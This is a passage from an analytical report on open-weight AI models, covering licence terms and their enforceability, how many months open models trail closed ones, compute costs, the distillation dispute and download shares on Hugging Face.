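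The start-up could also change what it sells. Moonshot's definition of a hosting business excludes products with the model "solely embedded within specific features or harnesses". That exclusion would probably cover a finished drafting tool, so the start-up could pass $20 million a year without an agreement. But a drafting tool with an open text box gives users a good deal of control over the inputs, so Moonshot and the start-up could disagree about whether it is a hosting business.

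If a large cloud company bought the start-up, the buyer's hosting business and revenue would count too, and even the drafting tool would require Moonshot's agreement. The clause therefore makes it slightly harder for large cloud companies to buy businesses that build on K3.

### Why enforcement is uncertain

A copyright licence works because copying a protected work without permission is illegal, so anyone who wants to copy it legally has to accept the owner's conditions. RedMonk points out that the law hasn't settled whether copyright covers weights at all, because copyright protects human expression and a computer calculates the weights during training. If courts decide that copyright doesn't apply, people won't need the developer's permission to copy weights, and the conditions attached to that permission will lose most of their force.

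A developer could still rely on contract law, which binds only people who have agreed to the terms. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* (2024), which covers an earlier model, treats anyone who uses or distributes that model as having accepted the terms. The K3 licence has no such wording and is written as a grant of permission with conditions, so it seems to depend more on copyright. Even with an acceptance clause, a developer would struggle to bind someone who got the weights from a third party and never saw the terms.

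Licence terms can also get lost when someone publishes a derivative. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4* (2026) is a compressed version of Alibaba's largest model. Its page gives NVIDIA's Open Model Agreement as the governing terms and lists the original Qwen model only under "Additional Information". NVIDIA (2026) wrote the agreement for general use, and it describes covered works as commercially usable and lets people distribute derivatives. A host that read only these terms would not learn about Alibaba's $50 million threshold.

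NVIDIA may have Alibaba's permission for this. Without it, NVIDIA could not give away rights that belong to Alibaba, and the threshold would still apply to the extent that copyright protects the weights. The host would then have broken the rule without knowing it existed. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* page has the same arrangement, but it matters much less there because the model is under the MIT licence, which has no threshold.

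Some licences, such as Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen Research License Agreement*, require anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. It is less clear whether this requirement applies when people share only an adapter, which contains none of the original weights, or a model trained on another model's answers.

Developers also have to find out when someone owes them something under a licence. Customers of a hosted product see only its answers, and may not know which model produced them. According to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 and 2.5 models on Moonshot's K2.5, whose licence has the same display rule as K2's. To tell whether the rule applies to a product like this, Moonshot needs to know its base model and either its number of users or its revenue.

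Large cloud providers will probably comply with the licences even if enforcement is legally doubtful. They are easy to find, lawsuits would be expensive for them to defend, and they want good relations with the developers whose next models they hope to offer. A small host in another country has less to lose, but the thresholds exempt small hosts, so weak enforcement may matter less in practice than the legal doubts suggest.

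### The OpenMDW licence and the open-source label

Software is only a small part of a model release, and licences written for software fit the rest poorly. The Linux Foundation, which supports many free-software projects, has tried to write a licence that suits models better. RedMonk reports that the foundation's OpenMDW-1.1 licence already covers 19 NVIDIA models and others from IBM, Poolside and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

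In mid-August 2026 the foundation asked the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that approves open-source licences, to approve the licence. By early September the discussion had passed 90 messages, and the OSI had not made a decision. RedMonk thought concerns about the licence's triggers and definitions could still cause the application to fail.

Approval by the Open Source Initiative (OSI) would make OpenMDW more attractive to companies whose legal departments prefer licences from the OSI's list. It would not be enough to make the models open source under the OSI's separate definition for AI, which also asks developers to share code and information about the data. The OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that half of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla report have an approved licence, but that this alone doesn't mean they meet the definition.

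The label has been disputed in Moonshot's case too. Maffulli (2025) asked the OSI's mailing list about K2's display rule that July, in *A new kind of badgeware license?* Badgeware is software whose users must show its maker's name. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently calling K3 "open weight" rather than open source.

### Contracts for closed models

Most companies get closed models directly from the developer or through a cloud. Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from many developers, but AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* page says that the seller's licence agreement may apply. A customer who uses an AI21 Labs model, for example, buys it from that company and accepts its terms. One cloud account can therefore involve several suppliers with different terms on price, permitted use and termination.

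Renting an open-weight model through a cloud can also bring legal protection that downloading it does not. ABC Money reports that Amazon will indemnify customers who use Ergo through Bedrock against intellectual-property claims over the model's output. Moonshot offers K3's weights and their output "as is" and disclaims liability for them. A company that hosts K3 itself gains control over the model but takes on legal risk that a paid service might have covered.

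A developer can also agree to sell through only one cloud. In August 2025, when Microsoft had exclusive rights to offer OpenAI's API on its Azure cloud, OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. GeekWire explains that this put them outside the exclusive agreement, so any cloud could offer them. Amazon's *OpenAI open weight models available today on AWS* announced that customers could use OpenAI models on AWS for the first time. The models that OpenAI sold through its API stayed under the agreement.

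Contracts for closed models can forbid customers from using the models' answers to train a competing model. RedMonk notes that companies usually object to this practice, called distillation, as a breach of their terms of service, because the copyright claim is uncertain. Contracts can prevent only some distillation, because people who collect answers that customers have posted online have not accepted the terms.

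Some downloadable models have commercial restrictions more like those of a closed model. According to IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026), one of Mistral's licences requires companies of any size to get a separate agreement before supplying the model in any commercial activity. For a business, such a model is more like a free trial than a model released under the Apache licence, which allows commercial use without a separate agreement.

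The two kinds of licence differ most clearly when a relationship ends. If a closed developer stops serving a customer in breach of their contract, the customer loses the model immediately and has to sue. If a host ignores the K3 licence, Moonshot has to sue, and the host can keep running the model in the meantime. Under its terms, Apache 2.0's copyright grant is perpetual and irrevocable. The K3 licence has no termination clause, but it isn't stated to be irrevocable either, so Moonshot could argue that it can revoke it. Even so, possession of the weights probably matters more for control over access than the licence's wording.

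### Developers decide again with each release

A licence covers a particular model and gives no rights to the next one. OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 before publishing them, and then kept GPT-3 closed. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable* links this change to a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. EMARKETER's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models* reports that in January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models that August.

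Meta has changed direction twice on releasing weights. It published two Llama 4 models in April 2025 and previewed a larger one, Behemoth, whose weights it never released. In spring 2026 it announced Muse Spark, a closed model that it described as unsuitable for open sourcing. In October, CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reported that Meta had published an open-weight version.

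Alibaba released the weights of many Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025. Jordamøn (2026) counted three more closed releases within three days in spring 2026 and saw them as part of a shift away from open weights. VentureBeat also described Qwen3.7-Max as proprietary. But in August Alibaba released the weights of its next Max model, contrary to what its releases over the previous year had suggested.

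Even that release was partial. According to the Qwen page for the downloadable model, the version on Alibaba's own cloud also accepts images, has built-in tools and handles longer inputs by default. Alibaba can therefore publish the weights and still give customers a reason to pay for its service.

Amazon also reversed its position quickly. At its 2025 conference Matt Garman, the head of its cloud business, said he wouldn't give away a model that had cost billions to build. Amazon's Nova models were available only through its cloud. The company released Ergo, an open-weight model, at the same conference a year later. ITWeb's *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* quotes its senior vice-president Peter DeSantis saying that customers wanted a competitive open model and worried about relying on Chinese developers. An American alternative also benefits Amazon, which sells the hosting and designed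 the chip that runs Ergo fastest.

Developers can make a release less useful by delaying it. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers have often taken 100 days or more, when they have published them at all. Until the weights are out, the developer can sell access without competition from other hosts.

These changes don't take away models that people already have. When Moonshot tightened its terms for K3, the earlier terms still applied to K2, and a host with a copy of K2 could keep selling access without an agreement. Likewise, people who downloaded Llama 4 before Meta made Muse Spark a closed model can still use their copies under the Llama 4 terms.

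## How far open models trail, and what they cost to train and run

Open weights restrain closed developers more when new open models catch up quickly, because older open models become poorer substitutes as closed models improve. Most estimates from 2026 put open models three to eight months behind, and much of the variation comes from how people measure the lag.

### How to measure a lag

The usual way to measure how far open models trail is to take an open-weight model's score on a test and find when a closed model first scored as high. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) does this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index meant for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown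 to 93 days.

An open model's lag is shortest on the day it is released. Raschka puts the release-day lag at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, with no clear trend. The lag then grows by a day every day until the next release, so people who rely on open models face longer lags between releases than these figures show.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, included those months by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It then found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, slightly more than the three months it found for January 2023 to October 2025.

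The phrase "not significantly better" makes a large difference to the measured lag. The scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6, for example, has a confidence interval from about 148 to 159. Epoch AI therefore recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This test gives a lag of roughly four months, the time until an open model might have caught up. Requiring the open model to have the higher score outright gives an average lag of six months, the time until it probably has caught up.

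Gaps in points are harder to compare over time than gaps in months, because publishers change the tests in their indexes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader in September. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave scores of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, a gap of 18 points. Closed models had improved in the meantime, but the index's publisher, Artificial Analysis, had also changed its method, and Chinese models did somewhat worse on the added tests, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the models rather than the tests.

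### Why estimates for the same model differ

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several groups measured it within weeks. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7, which was two months old, and the newer Opus 4.8. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index to match GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.4, a lag of 3.4 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and compared its cyber capabilities with those of Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

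How far open models appear to trail depends largely on the choice of tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored about 91 percent. On PortBench, a private test CAISI wrote in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or because its questions have leaked into their training data, but they can't easily do so for a private one.

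The disagreement was larger for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about two months behind. CAISI (2026) put it eight months behind, using nine benchmarks that it had committed to before seeing the results. Its method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model $i$ has a capability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

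$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimates the model capabilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then puts them on a scale where each 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

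*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap. People who run them often use outside hosts to keep their questions from the developer, and a host that runs the model badly makes it look weaker. Poor hosting can't easily explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on cloud machines it had set up itself and reproduced the developer's own score on GPQA Diamond.

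Lags also depend on the skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short cyber tasks and just under seven months behind on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. AISI summarises this as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than that summary suggests. On the main simulated network, it fell short of a seven-month-old Claude model that was not at the cyber frontier even when new.

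Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. That index uses different tests from AISI's, so the higher figure isn't good evidence that the gap had widened since July. Mozilla's estimate uses measurements by METR, a research organisation that rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

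| Date (2026) | Source | What the estimate covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them not public | About 8 months |
| May | Epoch AI | Best open model each day since January, on an index of many benchmarks | 4 months on average, or 6 under the stricter test |
| June | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
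| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| September | Mozilla | Length of tasks that models complete | 4.4 months |
| October | Barry | GLM-5.3 on a cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo on an index for comparison over time | 93 and 177 days |

For a buyer whose work resembles the public benchmarks, open models seem to trail closed ones by about three or four months. For unfamiliar or long tasks, private tests are more trustworthy, and they suggest a lag of six months or more. CAISI's trend lines compare American with Chinese models, which was nearly the same as comparing closed with open models in early 2026. The two comparisons will differ more as American companies publish weights and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed.

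### Where open models lead and where they trail

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Developers judge the test by voting on the results without knowing which model made them. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took the win as a sign that Chinese AI companies had caught up.

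A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published joint tests of the same model's cyber skills. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards exploiting them. K3 scored 32 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most capable models reached the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none.

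K3 did better in a simulated company network, where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had done so in six or seven of ten.

The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Paying customers get the models with those safeguards on, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. These scores therefore overstate the gap in what an ordinary user can get the models to do.

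Open models came out ahead in a smaller test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the security company A Security planted 14 flaws in each of several web applications and had seven models look for them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. But each model worked inside A Security's system of agents and started from a prepared list of leads, which removed much of the planning that the simulated network requires. The company tested no Anthropic models.

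Outside security, Mozilla reports that K3 was almost level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks in a computer terminal, scoring 88.3 against 88.8. K3 was further behind Claude Fable 5 on professional office work, where the 92-point gap in ratings would mean graders prefer Fable 5's answer about 63 percent of the time. The largest difference was in finding several facts scattered through a very long text, where Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41 percent. Mozilla notes that vendors ran most of the task comparisons themselves. *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on Epoch AI's own test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs.

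Given these results, a single estimate of how far open models trail is a poor guide to competition. An open model can hold down the price of website design, where customers might already prefer it, but a law firm searching a million words of documents has little reason to switch to one.

### What a few months are worth

METR's measure, the 50 percent time horizon, is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla estimates that the horizon of the best closed models doubles every 5.5 months and that open models are 4.4 months behind. The lag then corresponds to a ratio in task length of

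$$2^{4.4/5.5} = 2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$$

Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Dividing by 1.74 gives about 7 hours for an open model released at the same time. Mozilla concludes that both open and closed models can do tasks of under eight hours and that neither can do tasks of more than twelve. But a model with a 12-hour horizon by definition fails half of 12-hour tasks, and it presumably completes some longer ones, so the horizon is not the sharp limit that Mozilla's conclusion assumes.

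If progress speeds up, the same lag in months becomes a larger difference in ability. With a doubling time of three months instead of 5.5, a lag of 4.4 months would mean a 2.8-fold difference. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer thezvi puts K3 at least four months behind, and more likely six, but adds that more progress now happens each month than before.

Mozilla also finds that open models' horizons double faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and none of the later estimates show open models catching up that quickly, so this is weak evidence that they will catch up at all.

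The ratio hardly matters for many purchases. A company that needs a model to sort customer complaints can choose on price and convenience if year-old models already do the job well. The lag gives closed developers pricing power mainly for work that only the newest models can do.

### Models that developers keep to themselves

All these estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes available to testers. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI warns that leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Both think the true gap could therefore be larger than their figures.

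If a developer uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, an open model that is four months behind the public release is seven months behind what the developer's own staff use. At Mozilla's doubling time for closed models, the extra three months raise the ratio of closed to open task length from about 1.7 to 2.4. If the developer never releases the model, the lag is indefinite and public benchmarks won't measure it.

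Developers of open models have private models too. Moonshot had K3 running before it announced the model on 16 July, and published the weights later that month. If open and closed developers hold models back for equally long, the gap between the developers is about the same as the gap between their releases. Everyone else, including customers, universities and small companies, can use neither group's private models.

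Internal models matter most for the concentration of AI development, because a developer can use one to write code and run experiments for its successor, and outsiders don't have the same tool. It is uncertain how much time this saves, but open models can't offset the advantage until someone publishes the weights of a comparable model.

### The compute that training still takes

A company that downloads published weights avoids the cost of training that model. Training the next model still requires computing power, which researchers measure in arithmetic operations. Epoch AI publishes estimates of the computing power used to train several models and marks those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

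| Model | Access | Release | Training compute ($10^{24}$ operations) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | August 2025 | 4.9 | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the computing power. It used just over a quarter of the computing power OpenAI had used for GPT-4 almost three years before. Catching up seems to take much less computing power than leading, perhaps because followers know which methods worked, have better techniques by the time they start, or learn from the leader's outputs. Grok 4 shows that more computing power doesn't guarantee a better score.

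Even the cheaper run requires a lot of hardware. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT accelerator at $10^{15}$ 8-bit operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 5,000 of them would take about 34 days to finish a run of Kimi K2.5's size and more than a year to finish one of GPT-5's estimated size. Estimates like these usually leave out failed runs and experiments before the final run, and they don't cover staff or data.

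The figures suggest that a well-funded company can train a model near the frontier without matching the leader's spending, so there can be more than three or four capable developers. A university or an ordinary start-up still can't train such a model, regardless of which weights it downloads.

Governments can also restrict access to hardware. Chinese developers had rented American-designed chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, but Tom's Hardware reports that the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on such rentals in 2026. Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases as a result. The weights of GLM-5.2 remain available, but Z.ai may not be able to rent the machines it needs for the model's successors.

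### The hardware needed to run a model

Kimi K3's 4-bit weights take up 1,400 gigabytes. Nvidia's Rubin R200 accelerator has 288 gigabytes of memory, so five can hold the weights, with almost no memory left for the text that users send. At 8 bits, it takes ten. The Ascend 950DT has 144 gigabytes, so it takes ten at 4 bits and twenty at 8 bits. The accelerators also need fast connections between them, because each holds only part of the model.

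Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, since the next token may use different weights.

By contrast, Qwen3.8-27B takes 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits and 54 at 16 bits, and runs on a single processor. Its quality is lower, however. It scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index in November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. In Mozilla's September comparison, which used an earlier version of the index, the best model that runs on one server scored ten points below the top model, and the best that runs on one graphics processor scored 23 points below it. Small models do improve. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier models of a year earlier or less.

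Large models are also expensive to run for a customer who can't keep the machines busy. If a server rents for $50 an hour, a company that uses it 5 percent of the time pays $1,000 for each hour of actual work. A host that combines many customers and keeps it busy 90 percent of the time pays about $56. Most companies will therefore rent access to a large open model, and the hosts with the most customers will have the lowest costs.

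Renting can be cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The hardware needed for a large model is therefore a barrier mainly to those who want to use it independently. A customer can usually change hosts if one refuses service, but a customer who wants to depend on no host has to buy several accelerators or accept a weaker model.

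### The dispute over distillation

Distillation may partly explain why catching up costs so little, if Chinese developers have trained on American models' answers as their accusers claim. Tom's Hardware reports that many people believe distillation explains much of the Chinese developers' progress, and that several of the leading developers deny it. thezvi judges Kimi K3 to be "somewhat distilled".

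The accusation is hard to assess partly because it combines several claims. A closed developer can search its records for accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions. Finding them would show that someone collected answers, but not necessarily who did it or whether they trained a model on them. Even if training were proven, it would still be unclear how much the answers helped. The accused developer could have used them for a small part of its data and got most of its improvement from its own work.

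Test results don't settle the matter either. A distilled model might do well on familiar kinds of questions and worse on new ones, which fits the gap between public and private benchmarks. But training towards public tests would produce the same pattern without any copying. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's weak results on exploits. Closed models may refuse most requests for exploits, which would leave few answers to copy. K3's developer may instead have had less computing power or less interest in the skill.

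Closed developers have started to make distillation harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and developers increasingly hide the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This reasoning is useful to anyone copying the model because it shows the steps as well as the result. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek now faces this problem. It also gives an estimate of a nine-month lag if the defences slow Chinese developers further, but this is a projection with no published calculation.

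If open developers depend heavily on distillation, the defences against it should make their lag grow. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release was 64 days, shorter than K3's 95, but it came out only weeks after Anthropic described its defences, so most of its training had probably finished by then. The restrictions on renting chips arrived at about the same time as the defences, so if the lag does grow in 2027, it will be hard to tell which of the two caused it.

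If open developers depend heavily on closed ones, open weights are a weaker check on concentration than the lag suggests. The leaders could lengthen the lag by hiding more of their models' reasoning, screening customers more strictly, or keeping their best models to themselves. Followers could not overtake the leaders through imitation alone, although they could improve a distilled model with their own training. Customers would still benefit from cheaper copies a few months later, but the supply of new open models would depend partly on decisions by the companies those models are supposed to compete with.

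## Who downloads, adapts and uses open models

An open model restrains closed developers only if customers adopt it or could plausibly do so. Researchers can't observe most adoption directly, since a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines has no reason to tell anyone. They rely on downloads from the Hugging Face Hub, the derivatives people publish there, requests routed through OpenRouter, and surveys of developers. Chinese open models now lead American ones in downloads, derivatives and routed requests, but closed models still earn nearly all the revenue.

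### Five years of downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* uses the longest record, which covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, and the team used internal logs that are more precise than the public counts. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads.

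Even after that, automated downloads inflate the figures for old models. For example, vLLM, a program that runs models on servers, downloads a small model called OPT-125M during testing, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. The main results therefore count a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 percent of open-model downloads. By 2025 their share was marginal, and the share of developers outside the top twenty had risen from 20 percent to more than half. The share of companies of all kinds fell from about 70 to 37 percent, while that of unaffiliated individuals rose from 17 to 39 percent. The shift started with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Thousands of volunteers made adapters for it that imitate particular artistic styles.

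In 2021 the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of download concentration was about 3,000 for developers and 6,000 for countries. Both indexes then fell steeply, but they began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen gained downloads. The paper's wording suggests that the two 2021 figures are the other way round, but a developer index of 6,000 would require one company to have more than 70 percent of downloads, and the top three together had at most 60 percent.

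Much of what users and communities do is adapt and repackage models that others trained. In the year to August 2025, the most downloaded developer on the Hub was lmstudio-community, a group that converts other developers' models into formats that run well on personal computers. It accounted for 16.4 percent of downloads, and together with two similar groups for over 22 percent. Repackaging can't explain the whole shift, because the three American companies also lose their dominance when downloads of derivatives are credited to the developer of the base model. Still, these figures are much better evidence that more people can adapt and distribute models than that more people can train them.

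### Chinese and American shares

The size of China's lead depends on who is credited with each download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives China 17.1 percent of downloads for the year to August 2025 and the United States 15.8 percent. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces a table from the same project that gives China 44.2 percent and the United States 27.9 percent.

A download of a volunteer group's compressed copy of DeepSeek-R1 can count toward an online community or a Chinese company. The Decoder probably counts it toward the company, since its table shows much smaller shares for individual users and online groups than the paper does. The Decoder must also count downloads more loosely, because it lists 2.7 billion for China alone, more than the total in the paper's whole data set.

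*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) avoids part of this problem by tracking about 1,500 well-known language models and leaving out image generators and the small models used for search and classification. In its data, Chinese models overtook American ones at the end of July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. The report grew out of a campaign for more American open models, so Lambert and Brand have a reason to stress the Chinese lead. But Hugging Face (2026), which hosts models from both countries, also reported in March that Chinese models had the largest share of the past year's downloads.

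| Measure | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of models under a year old, credited to the uploader (*Economies of Open Intelligence*) | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17% | 16% |
| Downloads of popular new models (The Decoder) | 2025 | 44% | 28% |
| Downloads from the Hub (Hugging Face) | Year to March 2026 | 41% | Not stated |
| Downloads of about 1,500 language models (Lambert and Brand) | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 36% |
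| New derivatives of those models (Lambert and Brand) | February 2026 | 70% | About 26% |
| Tokens processed by the ten most used open models on OpenRouter (Lambert and Brand) | January 2026 | 73% | At most 27% |

Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models in March 2026, and their downloads have grown quickly since. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* cites a Hugging Face count of 2,045 million Qwen downloads in 2026 up to mid-August. Fortune (2026) reports 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta on the same platform.

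Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads in six months, nearly 50% more than Hugging Face counted over a longer period. Both figures may be right, because Hugging Face can't count downloads from ModelScope, Alibaba's own distribution platform. It is impossible to tell without knowing how Alibaba counted.

### Small and old models take most of the downloads

A small fraction of models accounts for almost all downloads. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of the platform's August report, says that 1.5 percent of the 2.96 million model repositories, or about 44,000, account for 99.2 percent of downloads. In March, Hugging Face had claimed a more extreme concentration, with 200 models receiving 49.6 percent of downloads. That claim looks like a misreading of *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which gives the same percentage for the 2,875 models that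 ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one of 265 weeks.

Few of the most downloaded open models compete with frontier chatbots. According to The AI Wire, people and programs downloaded all-MiniLM-L6-v2 1.55 billion times in seven months of 2026, three-quarters as many downloads as the entire Qwen family had. It is a small embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that a search program can compare passages by meaning. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded repositories date from 2022 and none from 2026. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 percent of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent.

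Small models also get most of the downloads among well-known language models. Lambert and Brand find that about 75 percent of downloads go to models with fewer than 10 billion weights. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all models from OpenAI, NVIDIA, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Downloads are a poor measure of how much people use the large open models closest to the frontier, because a hosting provider needs only one copy to serve all its customers. Coding agents now also contact the Hub directly, so some of its traffic doesn't come from a person choosing a model.

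To compare models more fairly, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by the tenth-highest count for models of similar size at the same age. After six months, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about twenty times as many downloads as the tenth-placed model in its class. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super also started far ahead of its class, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below the tenth-placed model in its own. American developers can evidently still attract many users when they release a strong model, even though they trail in total downloads.

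### How concentrated the downloads are

Lambert and Brand's regional totals add up to 2,036 million downloads, of which Qwen has 46.3 percent and Meta's Llama 23.4 percent. These two alone contribute

$$46.3^2 + 23.4^2 \approx 2{,}690$$

points to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. The remaining 30 percent adds very little if it belongs to many small developers. It adds about 315 points in the most concentrated case that fits the regional totals, with a single company behind all the other Chinese models, another behind the other American ones and a third behind the European ones. The index is therefore between about 2,700 and 3,000, which counts as highly concentrated.

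The download shares in *Economies of Open Intelligence* give a very different result for the same platform. In the year to August 2025, the ten leading developers contribute 463 points to the concentration index. Each of the others has at most the tenth developer's share of 2.2 percent, so together they add at most about 100 points. A total below 600 would suggest that no firm dominates the market.

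Part of the gap comes from the dates, since Qwen grew a great deal between August 2025 and March 2026. More of it probably comes from which models are counted. Lambert and Brand count only mainstream language models and ignore repackaged copies published by others. In the lower figure, which covers every kind of model, a volunteer group that repackages Qwen counts as Alibaba's competitor. The higher figure is more relevant to someone asking who supplies the language models that others build on.

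Lambert and Brand give a total of more than 3 billion downloads for the models they track but don't reconcile it with the regional totals. Their counts are cumulative, so they include Llama downloads from years when Qwen was much less popular. The counts also leave out closed models, which a competition authority would be unlikely to exclude when defining the market.

The index also means something different when the product is free. A company with 46 percent of sales in an ordinary market may be able to raise its price, but Alibaba receives nothing for a download. Its share instead gives it influence, because if it stopped publishing weights, or put its strictest licence on every new model, more people would have to change their plans than if any other open developer did so.

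### Who builds on which models

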